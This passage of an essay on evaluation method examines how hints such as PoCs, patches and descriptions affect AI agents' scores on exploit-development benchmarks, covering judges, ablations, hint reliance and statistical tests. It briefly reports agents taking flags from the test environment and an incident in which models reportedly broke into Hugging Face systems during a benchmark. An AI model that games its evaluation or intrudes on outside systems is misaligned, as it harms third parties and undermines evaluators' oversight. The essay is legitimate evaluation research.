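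Changing the model made a bigger difference. With nothing security-specific added, the average in Codex CLI rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5. Researchers who introduced a new scaffold while moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 could wrongly credit the scaffold with about 12 points that came from the model. The spending limit per challenge also rose, from $0.75 for GPT-5 to $5 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges for $0.75 or less each.

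The choice of plain agent affects the residual, however. With GPT-5, OpenCode averaged 53.4% and a third coding agent, Pi, averaged 50.0%. Measured against Pi, MAPTA's residual would have been almost 27 points instead of 9.6. The study sensibly used the strongest of the three, Codex CLI, as its baseline, since a weak baseline makes any specialised system look good. Codex CLI may have an advantage because OpenAI makes both the tool and the models.

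The residuals are also uncertain because the study compared new runs of the plain agent with published scores for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2. Budgets differed, and about 40 of the 104 targets needed repairs before they would run. Differences between test setups can be much larger than these residuals. For example, two teams' EVMbench scores differed by at least 21 points.

Repeated runs of the plain agent can close the gap, but they cost more. Codex CLI solved 81 different challenges across its two runs with GPT-5, compared with MAPTA's 80. The two runs cost about $55 in total, while MAPTA reported spending $21. On these figures, MAPTA's scaffold reduced cost more than it made new challenges solvable.

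*Baselines Before Architecture* also tested whether security advice in the prompt would help on its own. The default prompt led to 70 successes in both runs. A detailed security prompt led to 64 and 58, and one that replaced the whole system prompt led to 60 and 68. Both also cost more than the default. The results are only weak evidence that such prompts do harm, because each prompt was run twice and 22 challenges changed between success and failure in identical runs with the default prompt. But they do show that testers can't assume expert instructions will help.

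Mythos Preview reportedly had an extra instruction file on ExploitGym and led GPT-5.5 by about 4 points. On XBOW, changing only the prompt lowered the average success rate by 6 to 9 points. The tasks and models differ, but if the file had an effect of similar size, it could account for the whole lead, or it could have lowered Mythos Preview's score. Running Mythos Preview without the file, on the same tasks and in the same scaffold, would measure the file's effect.

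## What transcripts show about the use of hints

Comparing success rates with and without a hint measures how much the hint helps on average, but not how the agent succeeded in a particular run. Testers can learn that from the transcript, which records the agent's messages, the commands it ran and the output it received. The transcript usually shows whether the agent exploited the flaw described in the hint or a different one. It can also show which material the agent opened and what it did next.

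### Which flaw the agent exploited

ExploitGym credits an agent only if it captures the flag and an AI judge decides that it exploited the intended flaw. Besides the transcript, the judge receives the task's inputs and the files the agent produced, and it should also reject runs that reproduced a known public exploit. Wang and colleagues published both counts for every model:

| Model | Flags captured | Credited successes | Share credited | Not credited |
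|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 66.7% | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 77.8% | 2 |

(The paper prints 56.7% for GPT-5.5, but 120 out of 210 is 57.1%.)

The gaps between models depend on whether credited successes or flags are counted. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 credited successes but only 16 flags. GPT-5.5 has 2.2 times as many credited successes as GPT-5.4 and 3.2 times as many flags, so its improvement over GPT-5.4 looks smaller when measured by credited successes.

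Wang and colleagues read some of the transcripts themselves and noticed two patterns in the uncredited runs. More often, the agent found a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one and switched to it. In rarer cases, it decided that the supplied flaw couldn't be exploited and searched the rest of the program by reading the source code or, occasionally, by fuzzing (running the program on many automatically generated inputs).

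An agent that searches the whole program and exploits a flaw it finds has done every stage of the work. This is stronger evidence of independent capability than a credited success, even though it adds nothing to the agent's score. More often, the description and the PoC lead the agent to the right part of the program, and it then exploits a different flaw from the one described. These runs are harder to interpret because the hint probably helped the agent find the flaw. Some uncredited runs may involve no discovery at all, because old software has other publicly known flaws that a model may remember.

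A defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is needs the credited count, while someone who runs the software needs the flag count, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. Publishing both also helps readers interpret later scores. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives an ExploitGym score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Forkast gives 33.7% for GPT-5.6 with six hours per task. Readers need to know which count these figures use to compare them with the original results, in which GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% of the 898 tasks by credited successes and 23.4% by flags.

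### How far to trust the judge

Wang and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, against human experts. Two of the researchers labelled 59 runs that had captured a flag and dropped one because neither was sure. Of the other 58 runs, 30 used the intended flaw and 28 didn't. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the Claude judge on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge gave credit for an unrelated flaw.

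For the main results, both judges scored each run, and people settled the disagreements. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs (93.9%). Those 313 runs exclude the experiments that Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which only the Claude judge, the one that made mistakes, scored. No second judge therefore checked Mythos Preview's 157 successes.

Those mistakes probably don't change the ranking. The Claude judge wrongly credited 2 of the 28 runs that used another flaw. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, leaving 152. The sample is small, so the true error rate could be as high as 23.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Even then, Mythos Preview would still have about 136 successes, compared with GPT-5.5's 120.

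A judge relies on the task's definition of the intended flaw, and that definition is sometimes inconsistent. Many of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 CyberGym tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 (22.4%). In 110 of these, the description and the patch both concern a different flaw from the one that causes the reference crash. An agent given that description and the crashing input has hints about two flaws, and it isn't clear which one a judge should treat as intended. Ding and Wu didn't audit ExploitGym, so it's not known how many of its tasks have this problem.

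Ding and Wu also checked the PoCs from one complete CyberGym run by the model GLM-5.3, in which 1,286 PoCs passed by crashing only the vulnerable version of a program. They judged that 89 of these triggered the wrong flaw and that another 10 lacked enough evidence to tell. In a font library, for example, the model's PoC triggered an unrelated mistake in another part of the code, which the fixed version happened to repair as well. Excluding all 99 lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

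Wrong-flaw passes made up 21% of the passes on tasks with inconsistent materials (50 of 234), compared with 3.7% on tasks with no inconsistency (39 of 1,052). So when an agent triggers the wrong flaw, the hint may have misled it. A language model helped decide which flaw each input triggered, and Ding and Wu say these verdicts still need independent validation.

### An audit of how agents used patches

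Which flaw an agent exploits doesn't show how much it used the hint, so *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined what successful agents did with the hint. Each of its 100 tasks supplies two compiled versions of a real program, from before and after a security patch, without function names or debugging information. The agent gets no source code, description or PoC. The patched version is the hint, and the agent has to work out what changed, as an attacker might after a vendor releases an update.

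This hint takes a lot of work to use because the source code of the two versions differs by a median of 1,003 lines across about 30 files, far more than a typical CyberGym patch changes. Many of the differences may be unrelated to the flaw, and some may fix other flaws.

Wijayadi and colleagues scored two outcomes. An agent recovers the vulnerability if it submits an input that makes the old version fail but not the new one. It exploits the program if it retrieves a secret flag from a separate machine running the old version.

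| Agent | Vulnerabilities recovered (of 100) | Programs exploited (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

Exploiting any flaw in the program counts, unlike in ExploitGym. Codex exploited 20 programs, but on two of them it never submitted a valid trigger for the target flaw. People read the transcripts to reject flags that an agent took from the test environment or obtained through a command feature built into the program. This precaution is sensible because a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that during an internal ExploitGym evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to try to solve the benchmark.

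The audit of patch influence covers all 26 successful runs, on 22 different tasks:

| Influence of the patch | What the transcript contains | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A difference between the versions led the agent to the flaw it exploited | 13 | 4 |
| Indirect | A finding from the patch changed the agent's search without identifying that flaw | 7 | 0 |
| Unclear | Nothing connects the patch to the exploit | 0 | 2 |

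In three of the seven indirect cases, the patch led Codex to the component where it later found the flaw it exploited. In the other four, Codex identified a flaw from the patch, judged it too weak to be useful and looked elsewhere.

One of those four was on Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Codex noticed new checks in the patched version and confirmed that an input crashed only the old one. It concluded that this flaw might leak information but wouldn't give it control. It then found another flaw in a different part of the program and used it to get the flag. Comparing the versions helped Codex rule out the first flaw but didn't point to the one it exploited. ExploitGym's judge would probably still have denied credit for this run.

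The order of events also matters. On another program, Claude Code worked out how to exploit a different flaw before it made its discovery about the patch. The transcript shows a lot of work on the patch, but that discovery can't have led to the exploit. Wijayadi and colleagues rightly labelled the influence unclear.

These labels deserve less confidence than ExploitGym's verdicts. Codex with GPT-5.6 assigned them, and it had also produced 20 of the 26 successful runs it was labeling. Wijayadi and colleagues don't report comparing the labels with human ones. The labeling is also harder than the ExploitGym judge's task, because deciding what influenced a search takes more interpretation than identifying which flaw an exploit uses.

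### What happened without the patch

Wijayadi and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. Codex attempted 20 of the tasks with both versions of the program and with only the old one:

| | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities recovered | 11 | 18 |
| Programs exploited | 2 | 5 |
| Average cost per task | $36.59 | $31.42 |

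The ablation and the audit both suggest that the patch helps, but the audit makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the audit, the patch directly influenced 17 of the 26 successes (65%) and had at least some influence on 24 (92%). In the ablation, the patch added only three exploits. Even if Codex lost no tasks when it received the patch, McNemar's test on three gains gives a p-value of 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

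Repeated runs add to the doubt. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks. It averaged 2.3 exploits per run and exploited five tasks at least once. If these were the same tasks as in the ablation, with both versions supplied, then the run with five exploits was unusually lucky, and a typical run would have produced barely more than the two exploits Codex managed without the patch.

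The increase in recovered vulnerabilities, from 11 to 18, is less likely to be chance (p is between 0.016 and 0.065, depending on how many tasks Codex lost). But some of the increase comes from the scoring. An input earns credit only if the patched version handles it safely. An agent without that version can't tell which flaws the patch fixed, so it may find a real flaw that doesn't count. Exploit scores avoid this problem because any flaw in the program counts.

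In the transcripts, Codex used the patched version to locate changed code and to check that a candidate input crashed only the old version. On one task, it noticed that the fix recalculated a memory location after some data had moved, then exploited the old version's failure to recalculate it. Without the patched version, it was still exploring the program broadly when the run ended. This is only one pair of runs, but it gives a plausible account of how the hint helped.

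A second experiment shows that individual transcripts can be misleading. On 50 tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues gave the agents a description of the flaw along with the two versions of the program. Kimi went from no exploits to one. Its transcript shows it following the description to the right code and completing an exploit for $9.39, whereas without the description it had spent $56.30 on wrong ideas and failed. On one task, Codex also used the description to go straight to the relevant code, while without it Codex had explored unrelated code first. But Codex's total fell from 12 exploits to 10. The fall may be due to chance, but anyone who read only those two transcripts would have expected descriptions to raise the success rate noticeably.

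### Using a hint and needing it

A transcript can show that an agent opened a PoC, quoted it and built on it, but not that the agent would have failed without it. An agent that starts from an available patch might otherwise have found the same flaw later by reading the code, or found another that worked equally well. Wijayadi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their audit and say the ablation addresses it.

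The audit also lacks a comparison group, because it covers only the 26 successful runs out of 300. All three agents routinely compared the two versions, whether or not they succeeded. If the patch also guided the search in 65% of the failures, its presence in 65% of the successes wouldn't be evidence that it helped. The failures are also where testers would find runs in which a hint misled the agent. Labelling a random sample of failed runs by the same rules would provide the comparison.

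A hint can affect an agent's work even if the agent never mentions it. The model can use a description in the prompt at any step, and no command in the transcript will show when it does. Published transcripts may also omit some of the model's reasoning. "Unclear" in the CyberBinGym audit therefore means only that the record shows no connection between the hint and the agent's work.

Testers can find out whether an agent needed a hint by running it again without the hint, and whether the hint's content mattered by supplying a matched but incorrect hint instead. A transcript can make the first test more precise by showing when the agent first opened the PoC. Testers could restore the agent and the target to their state just before that moment, remove the file, and continue the run from there several times. The new runs would share all the earlier work, so their success rate would show how much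 the agent still needed the PoC at that point. This works only for material the agent opens during the run, because it has already read anything in the prompt.

### Hint reliance

Another approach is to calculate how likely the same run would have been without the hint. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this hint reliance. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole output. For an output τ, a task q and a hint h, hint reliance is

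ρ = log P(τ | q, h) − log P(τ | q)

If the output is equally likely with and without the hint, ρ is zero. If the hint makes it 100 times as likely, ρ is about 4.6, using natural logarithms.

Xia and colleagues average ρ over the successful outputs produced with the hint. Write p₁ for the success rate with the hint, p₀ for the rate without it and ρ̄ for the average. They prove that

ρ̄ = log(p₁ / p₀) + D

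where D measures how much the hint changes the mix of successful outputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is never negative. It follows that p₀ is at least p₁ × e^(−ρ̄). If a model succeeds 40% of the time with a hint and its average reliance is 1, it must succeed at least 14.7% of the time without the hint.

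Low reliance guarantees a certain level of unaided success, but high reliance doesn't prove that the model needs the hint. For example, a model might solve a task 40% of the time with or without a hint. With the hint, it always takes route A. Without it, only 1 in 100 of its successes uses route A, and the rest use route B. Each successful output with the hint is then 100 times as likely as it would be without it, so reliance is 4.6. The formula guarantees an unaided success rate of only 0.4%, although the real rate is 40% and the hint effect is zero. This could easily happen when a description steers an exploit agent towards one of several flaws in a program.

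Xia and colleagues designed the measure for training and used it to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. When a model failed every attempt at a problem, a second model wrote hints for it and received a lower reward for hints with high reliance. This discouraged hints that solved part of the problem, such as a finished factorisation instead of a suggestion to try factoring. Average accuracy on the main mathematics tests was 24.6% with this penalty and 23.7% without it for the smaller model, and 44.2% and 42.7% for the larger one. This is modest evidence that reliance captures something useful about hints for training, but it doesn't validate the measure for exploit agents.

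To calculate reliance, testers need the probability the model gives to each token of an existing output, both with and without the hint. They can get these probabilities from the model's weights or from an interface that scores text they supply. An ordinary transcript contains the tokens the model chose but not their probabilities, so outsiders who have only the transcript can't calculate reliance.

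Reliance on a hint is harder to measure in agent runs than in short mathematics answers. If the agent opens a PoC file, its contents appear in the command's output and may reappear in later commands, so deleting the hint from the prompt doesn't remove it. The command that opens the file would also be very unlikely if the prompt hadn't mentioned the file, so measured reliance would be high even for an agent that opened the PoC and then ignored it.

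In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the number of tokens so that long outputs don't get high values just for being long. In an exploit run of 20,000 tokens, a hint that made the whole run 100 times as likely would have a reliance of only 0.0002 per token, which is easy to mistake for no reliance. The guarantee about unaided success also applies to total reliance, not the per-token average. Testers with access to the probabilities might learn more by scoring a single early decision, such as which function the agent examines first.

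## How to report a hint's contribution fairly

To measure what a hint contributes, testers need at least two arms (sets of runs) that differ in only one respect. Which arms they need depends on what they want to claim:

| Claim | Arms to run | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this alone | The model with only the target and the goal, in a plain scaffold without coaching | The blocks on outside help, and a check for remembered solutions |
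| The hint helps this model | The model with and without the hint | Model version, scaffold, tasks, budget, number of runs and all other hints |
| The hint helps model A more than model B | Both models, each with and without the hint | Everything except the model and the hint |
| Model A beats model B | Both models with the same hints | Scaffold, prompt, tasks, budget and number of runs |
| The scaffold adds capability | The same model in this scaffold and in a strong plain one | Model version, hints (including any in the scaffold's knowledge base), tasks, budget and number of runs |
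| The system helps people | People with and without the system, assigned at random | Tasks, hints, time, training and other tools |

Comparisons between models are often less controlled than they appear. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues ran each model in its recommended scaffold, which is reasonable for comparing products but not models. They also set most models to the highest reasoning effort, but gave Claude Opus 4.7 a lower setting because it often stopped early. Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, and the lower setting may explain part of that gap.

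### Using the same tasks in every arm

Testers sometimes try a hint or a new scaffold only on tasks the agent has failed. This exaggerates the benefit, because the agent would solve some of those tasks on a second attempt anyway. In its original run with PoCs, GPT-5.4 failed 13 of KEX-bench's 25 Linux tasks, and its success rate later averaged about 41% over five more runs. If every task had that chance of success, rerunning the 13 failures with no changes would solve about five of them.

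Testing a scaffold only on tasks that agents have failed can also hide its benefit. Liu and colleagues tried the specialised scaffold PentestGPT V2 on AgentCyberRange cases that no agent had solved without hints. It solved none of them, and Liu and colleagues conclude that specialised scaffolding alone doesn't overcome the main obstacles. But a scaffold is most likely to make a difference on tasks that agents sometimes solve, which this test left out.

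Rerunning only successes can overstate the effect of a change. Wang and colleagues repeated each model's successful tasks with standard defences switched on, and GPT-5.5's total fell from 120 to 21. The defences must explain most of such a large drop, but some of the 120 would probably have failed a second time with the defences off, and there were no control runs to show how many.

Excluding runs can distort a comparison too. Suppose that without a PoC, a model never refuses and succeeds in 30 of 100 runs. With the PoC, it refuses in 40 of 100 runs and succeeds in 30 of the other 60. If testers drop the refusals, the PoC seems to raise success from 30% to 50%, although the number of successes hasn't changed. It is safer to count refusals as failures, report the number of refusals in each arm, and repeat only the runs that broke for technical reasons.

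### McNemar's test

When the same tasks appear in both arms, the tasks whose result changes carry the evidence. Let b be the number of tasks the agent solves only with the hint, and c the number it solves only without it. If the hint makes no difference, each changed task is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks how often n = b + c coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed result. If m is the smaller of b and c, then

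p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks from n. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.) With many changed tasks, testers can instead calculate (b − c)² / (b + c), which exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when the hint has no effect.

The reminders in ExploitBench provide a small example. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs without reminders and on 16 with them. Cheng and colleagues report that the two conditions together cover 21 bugs. If all three counts come from the same runs, Mythos Preview exploited 13 bugs in both conditions, five only without reminders and three only with them. Eight results changed, so

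p = 2 × (1 + 8 + 28 + 56) / 256 = 0.73

A split of five to three or worse would occur 73% of the time if the reminders had no effect.

The totals for each arm aren't enough to run this test. In the original runs on KEX-bench's Linux tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 5 tasks without PoCs and 12 with them. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the original five it lost:

| Tasks lost with the PoC | Tasks gained with the PoC | p |
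|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.14 |

Jang and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare scaffolds but not to compare runs with and without PoCs, and their paper lists results for individual tasks only for the runs without PoCs. The missing results may be in the evaluation artifacts they say they have released. Any paper could avoid this gap by including a table with one row per task and one column per arm.

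The test also assumes that the pairs of results are independent. Jang and colleagues got p = 0.035 when they compared Claude Code with OpenCode on 70 pairs, but those pairs come from only 45 tasks, because each Linux task appears once with a PoC and once without. A task that suits Claude Code in one condition may well suit it in the other, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

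### How much identical runs vary

McNemar's test on single runs can't distinguish a task the agent solves reliably from one it solved by luck, so testers have to repeat the runs. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with PoCs five more times on the 25 Linux tasks, and it solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of them. The average is 10.2 tasks, or 40.8%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points.

The runs without PoCs were not repeated. If their scores vary as much as those of the runs with PoCs, the difference between one run with PoCs and one without has a standard deviation of √(7.2² + 7.2²), or about 10 percentage points. The observed gain was 28 points (from 5 tasks to 12), which is 2.8 standard deviations.

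Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time, so these runs alone are only borderline evidence for GPT-5.4's gain. The 5% comes from the t distribution, which has wider tails to allow for the roughness of a standard deviation estimated from five runs. If the standard deviation were known exactly, the figure would be about 0.6%.

Assuming equal variation in the two arms is fairly safe. If GPT-5.4's true success rate without PoCs is 20% and its results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its measured rate can't exceed √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25), which is 8 points. The standard deviation of the difference between the arms would then be at most 10.8 points.

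The size of the gain is less certain. The original run with PoCs solved 12 tasks, more than the later average of 10.2. Using that average reduces the gain from 28 points to 21, and the single run without PoCs may also have been lucky or unlucky. Five runs without PoCs would take 125 attempts, and comparing two five-run averages would cut the standard deviation of the difference to about 4.5 points.

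This calculation applies only to GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI on these 25 tasks. Another model might vary more from run to run, and other kernel flaws might be easier or harder.

### Resampling by task

Jang and colleagues report two 95% intervals for GPT-5.4's success rate with PoCs. One reflects only the variation between runs, and the other also reflects the choice of tasks:

| Platform | Average success | Interval from repeated runs | Interval from resampling tasks |
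|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (25 tasks) | 40.8% | 31.9% to 49.7% | 28.8% to 52.8% |
| Windows (20 tasks) | 24.0% | 17.2% to 30.8% | 9.0% to 41.0% |

The Windows intervals differ greatly because GPT-5.4 kept solving the same few tasks, so its total changed little between runs. But a different set of 20 flaws might have contained far more or far fewer that it could exploit. More runs would barely narrow the wider interval, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by about 30%.

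The narrower interval is enough for a claim about KEX-bench itself, but a claim about kernel flaws in general needs the wider one and also depends on the benchmark's flaws being typical.

Testers can use the same method, the bootstrap, to calculate an interval for a hint's effect. They first subtract each task's success rate without the hint from its rate with the hint, which keeps the task's results from both arms together. Then they draw tasks at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the benchmark, and average the differences. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval.

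Suppose a PoC raises the success rate by 60 percentage points on 8 of 20 tasks, lowers it by 20 points on 2, and doesn't change it on the other 10. The average gain is 22 points, and resampling the tasks gives an interval of roughly 8 to 36 points. When several tasks share a flaw, as some in KEX-bench do, testers should resample flaws rather than tasks so that related results stay together.

This method also avoids the common mistake of overstating the sample size. KEX-bench has 990 results, but they come from 11 agents attempting the same 45 tasks in two conditions, and Jang and colleagues warn against treating them as independent tests.

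### Averages and best-of-k

If one arm reports average success and the other reports success in at least one of several runs, the difference doesn't measure the hint. GPT-5.5's results on AgentCyberRange's networks show how large the error can be. The table compares runs without hints to runs with the fullest hints:

| Measure without hints | Measure with hints | Success without | Success with | Apparent gain (points) |
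|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | Average of three runs | 31.7% | 46.3% | 14.6 |
| Best of three | Best of three | 43.9% | 68.3% | 24.4 |
| Average of three runs | Best of three | 31.7% | 68.3% | 36.6 |
| Best of three | Average of three runs | 43.9% | 46.3% | 2.4 |

The first two rows are both valid. The average shows what to expect from one attempt, and best-of-three shows what an attacker who can try three times gains. The last two rows mix the two measures, which could make the same hint look decisive or almost useless.

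Papers use similar labels for different measures. Liu and colleagues call the average of three runs "Pass@3 (Avg.)", while Jang and colleagues use pass@k for the share of tasks solved at least once. Writing "average of three runs" or "solved in at least one of three runs" is clearer.

The number of runs also has to match. Lee and Brumley had five runs per bug for the Anthropic models but three for the others, so they used only three of the five in their main results. Jang and colleagues checked their Windows logs for duplicate batches, which could have given some agents an unnoticed second chance, and found that none had affected the results.

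Cheng and colleagues report results from three benchmarks on the same page, each with a different number of attempts. On ExploitGym, they allow one attempt per task. On SCONE-bench, they give each model eight attempts at 12 recent contracts and count its best result. For their 21 ExploitBench bugs, they use six runs per bug, three with reminders and three without.

That combined count may explain the 21 full exploits that The Decoder and Infosecurity Magazine reported for Mythos Preview's coached runs. Cheng and colleagues also mention that another model achieved code execution on two bugs in a proprietary scaffold, which matches the articles' figure for GPT-5.5.

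### Turns, time, tokens or money

Lee and Brumley limit turns because time and cost depend on the provider. As evidence, they cite a roughly eightfold spread in turns between models under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, but the time limit didn't cause most of that spread. Opus 4.7 averaged 54 model calls per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 444, mainly because Opus stopped after 14 minutes on average. The fastest model, GPT-5.5, made about 5.4 calls per minute, and the slowest, GLM-5.1, made about 2.1. In the same time, the fastest model could therefore make about 2.6 times as many calls as the slowest, which still matters.

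Turns aren't equal units of effort. Lee and Brumley found that output per turn varies about threefold between models. They also prompt models to make several tool calls at once. If the runner counts these calls as one turn, models that follow the instruction get more actions from the same budget.

The choice of unit can even change which model looks faster. In the ExploitBench runs that reached an engine primitive, Mythos Preview took an average of 139 turns and 76 minutes, while GLM 5.1 took 192 turns and 60 minutes. (Only four GLM runs got that far.)

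A time limit makes sense when the question is whether an attacker can build an exploit before defenders install a patch. The length of the limit also affects comparisons between models. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

A spending limit suits questions about attackers with little money. An attacker could afford about five runs of GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI for the price of one in ExploitBench's own runner. A comparison at equal turns doesn't account for that price difference. But prices change, and costs depend on technical details. Lee and Brumley halved their costs without changing the scores by connecting directly to providers, which let them reuse stored prompt text. Under a spending limit, the same change would have effectively doubled every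 agent's budget.

The unit used to limit the agent matters less when measuring a hint's effect, because both arms use the same model and provider, but there are two exceptions. Reading the hint counts toward a token or spending limit, possibly on every turn. Under a time limit, the provider may be slower on the day one arm runs than on the day the other does, so testers should alternate between the arms.

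Limiting both steps and time makes failures harder to interpret. AgentCyberRange allows 500 steps and two hours per network. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes, so the time limit probably ended many of its runs, whereas GPT-5.5 averaged 85. Part of GPT-5.5's lead may therefore come from speed. Liu and colleagues built software that records whether each run ended in success, a timeout or an exhausted step budget. Publishing the number of runs with each outcome for every arm would show how often each limit ended a run.

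### Trials with people

To show that a system helps people, testers have to randomly assign people to work with or without it. The RAND trial by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues did this with 157 participants, and most of its estimates for complete chains of attack steps were not statistically significant.

The trial is too small for its non-significant results to rule out an effect large enough to matter. With two equal groups and about half the participants completing a task, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points, and it is wider for a subgroup such as the novices. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the 5% significance level would require about 390 people per group.

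A person who has solved a challenge remembers the solution, whereas testers can reset an agent. Trials with people therefore need separate groups, or different challenges in a random order.

Both groups also need the same hints. To learn whether AI helps more when people already have a PoC, researchers would need four groups, one for each combination of having or not having AI and the PoC. Measuring this interaction as precisely as the average effect of AI takes about four times as many people. Agent evaluations likewise need about four times as many independent runs, but runs are much easier to add.

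### How Anthropic describes the help

In their account of Mythos Preview's results, Cheng and colleagues describe most of the material the agents received, but the benchmark papers add important details:

| Topic | Anthropic's description | What the benchmark papers add or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material in ExploitBench | A vulnerable build of V8 and the patch | The bug's identifier, a description and documentation of the graded capabilities |
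| Reminders in ExploitBench | Warnings near the turn limit and encouragement to continue | A third reminder, to submit work after 50 turns without a submission |
| Starting material in ExploitGym | Source code, build scripts, a PoC, a description, the compiled program and a launch script | The patch exists, but testers withhold it by default |
| Prompts in ExploitGym | Identical for all models | An extra instruction file for Mythos Preview |
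| Who ran the Claude models on ExploitBench | Anthropic, with the benchmark's researchers checking the results and transcripts | The researchers alone, with credits from Anthropic |

The last disagreement matters because whoever runs a test decides which failed runs to restart and which settings to use. Outside checks of the transcripts reduce the risk that these choices skew the results, but readers still need to know who ran each test.

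Cheng and colleagues also treat the scores as further evidence that exploit development will require much less expertise. This is a claim about people, whom none of the three benchmarks tested. It is plausible because a novice could start an agent that then works alone. But in ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the agent received a known flaw and a working test environment, which a novice would have to obtain. A trial could measure how much work remains for the novice.

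### A model report

A report on a hint's contribution can fit in one paragraph. The figures in this one are invented:

> Model M, running in a plain coding agent, attempted each of 40 kernel flaws five times with a PoC and five times without. Every run included a description and the patch, and allowed up to 200 tool calls. The model succeeded in 22% of runs without the PoC and 41% with it, a gain of 19 points (95% interval from resampling flaws: 10 to 28). It solved 14 flaws at least once without the PoC and 23 with it. It refused in three runs without the PoC and five with it, and these count as failures. It reached the call limit in 31 runs without the PoC and 22 with it. The verifier rejected all 40 PoCs when testers submitted them unchanged, and a much weaker model solved one flaw with their help. All 40 flaws became public after the model's training cutoff. No runs withheld the description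 and patch, so the results don't show what the model can do alone.

An accompanying file should list every run, with its result and how it ended, so that readers can calculate other measures themselves.

### Which comparisons the benchmarks ran

None of the four benchmarks below published everything in that paragraph:

| Comparison | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | KEX-bench | AgentCyberRange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
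| No hints | No | No | No | Yes |
| Same model with and without a hint | No | No, though the benchmark allows it | Yes, for PoCs | Yes, at three levels |
| Different models in one scaffold | Yes, nine models | Yes, within Claude Code and Codex CLI | Yes, within each of three scaffolds | Yes, three models in Claude Code |
| Same model in two scaffolds | GPT-5.5 only | No | Closely matched for Sonnet 4.6 | No |
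| With and without coaching | Yes | No | No | No |
| Runs per task in each arm | Three | One | One, plus five repeats for GPT-5.4 with PoCs | Three |
| People with and without the system | No | No | No | No |

Jang and colleagues say KEX-bench's design follows the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a published set of best practices for testing agents. Each task has a reproducible vulnerable kernel, one specified primitive and a verifier that distinguishes that primitive from a crash. These features make an individual result more trustworthy, but they don't make up for a missing arm, such as one without the description and patch.

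Mythos Preview had the most successes on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but neither benchmark varied its hints, and the two benchmarks that did vary them didn't include Mythos Preview.
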